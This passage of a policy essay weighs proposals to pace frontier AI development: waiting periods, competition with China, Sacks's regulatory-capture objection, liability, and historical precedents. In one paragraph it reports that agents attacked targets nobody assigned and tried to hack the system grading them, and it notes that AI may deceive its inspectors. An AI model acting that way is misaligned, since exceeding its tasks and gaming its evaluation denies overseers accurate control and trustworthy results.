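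Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short and imagines six more generations of models before AI becomes extremely capable. With one wait per generation, 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Lifland's estimates are lower because work continues during each wait. Either way, Anthropic's experiment provides much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Even waits of 60 to 90 days would provide that much only if research nearly stopped. Amodei's plan would allow a regulator to extend the wait substantially.

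Lifland argues that getting risk down to a low level would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore an international agreement. Amodei is more optimistic about what American rules can achieve. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer on China combines tighter chip controls with confidence that the American lead allows reasonable precautions. This answer is plausible for a delay of a few months. For a delay of several years, the history of atomic weapons supports Lifland, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb about four years after the first American test.

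### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt to their own needs.

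The arithmetic supports part of this objection. If testing and audits cost $20 million for each model, that would equal about 0.05% of Anthropic's current annual spending on computing, but 40% of a start-up's $50 million budget. But Amodei's proposals concern the leading models, which few start-ups train. The objection would be much stronger if legislators set the threshold too low, or never raised it as training became cheaper. A threshold based on spending could instead exempt dangerous models, because dangerous abilities may eventually cost little to produce.

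*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks preferred making companies liable for harm to requiring approval. European rules that make software companies strictly liable for defective products take effect on December 9, 2026. Liability doesn't require a regulator to decide in advance which models are dangerous, but it works poorly for very large harms. A company worth $1 billion that takes a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage creates an expected loss of $10 billion, but its own expected loss is only $1 million. Amodei would keep liability alongside regulation, even for companies that follow the rules.

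### What the proposals would change

| Proposal | Main question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Tools to pace AI internationally | When |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | When |
| Government power to block models | When, and who controls |
| Testing and embedded evaluators | Who controls, and how people use AI |
| Liability for harm | How people use AI |

None of these proposals would permanently prevent advanced AI, but VandeHei and Allen describe one that comes closer. In a memo, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving that their safeguards work before they cross each threshold. If nobody could prove that a safeguard worked, such a limit might prevent a capability rather than only delay it.

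Sacks's objection is mainly about control, so the sides are partly arguing about different questions. A rule can slow dangerous research and also strengthen the largest companies. IBM's influence on the OSI committees is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

Design receives less attention, although early design choices are often easy to make and hard to reverse. None of Amodei's five principles requires a particular design. Regulators could, for example, require companies to keep the reasoning of leading models readable. Companies might accept such a rule if it reduced performance by a few per cent, but competition would make it much harder to maintain if unreadable reasoning worked far better. The rule would also be easier to introduce before companies designed their chips and software around unreadable reasoning.

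### Whether AI is too different for history to guide

One objection to all these comparisons is that no earlier technology could do almost any kind of work. Electricity is the closest precedent. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, use it to study how general-purpose technologies change warfare, and argue that the effects are broad, delayed and dependent on a country's wider industry. If AI follows the same pattern, the military advantage may be overwhelming but slow to arrive, which would leave more time for steering than Barnett and colleagues expect. But companies can copy software much faster than they could rewire factories, so the delay may be shorter.

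A more serious difference is that AI can help to build its successor. If models' abilities double every year, a company with a three-month lead has a model about 19% more capable than its rival's. If they double every month, the same lead makes its model eight times as capable. Rapid self-improvement would therefore make small early differences between companies matter more, as in Arthur's model of increasing returns. It might also make the arrival of powerful AI more certain, but who controls it more contingent.

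Some AI systems also act against their developers' wishes. Amodei's September essay describes how OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Earlier technologies such as nuclear reactors can fail dangerously, but they don't try to deceive their inspectors. Past cases can therefore show how companies and governments are likely to compete, but not whether people will be able to control AI once they build it.

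The objection also weakens the determinist case. Barnett and colleagues rely on the jet engine, the Aztecs and nuclear weapons, and they can't use those examples while dismissing counterexamples. Maas recommends being permissive in admitting historical evidence of both convergence and divergence. That seems right, provided that cases get more weight when their conditions resemble those of AI.

The biggest practical difference may be speed. Opponents of the American supersonic airliner campaigned for four years before they won, and aviation officials spent 17 years on a landing system they later abandoned. AI companies now measure their leads in months. A government that began to design inspections only after a dangerous model appeared would probably be too late. That is a good reason to develop the tools before deciding whether to use them, as the July letter requested.
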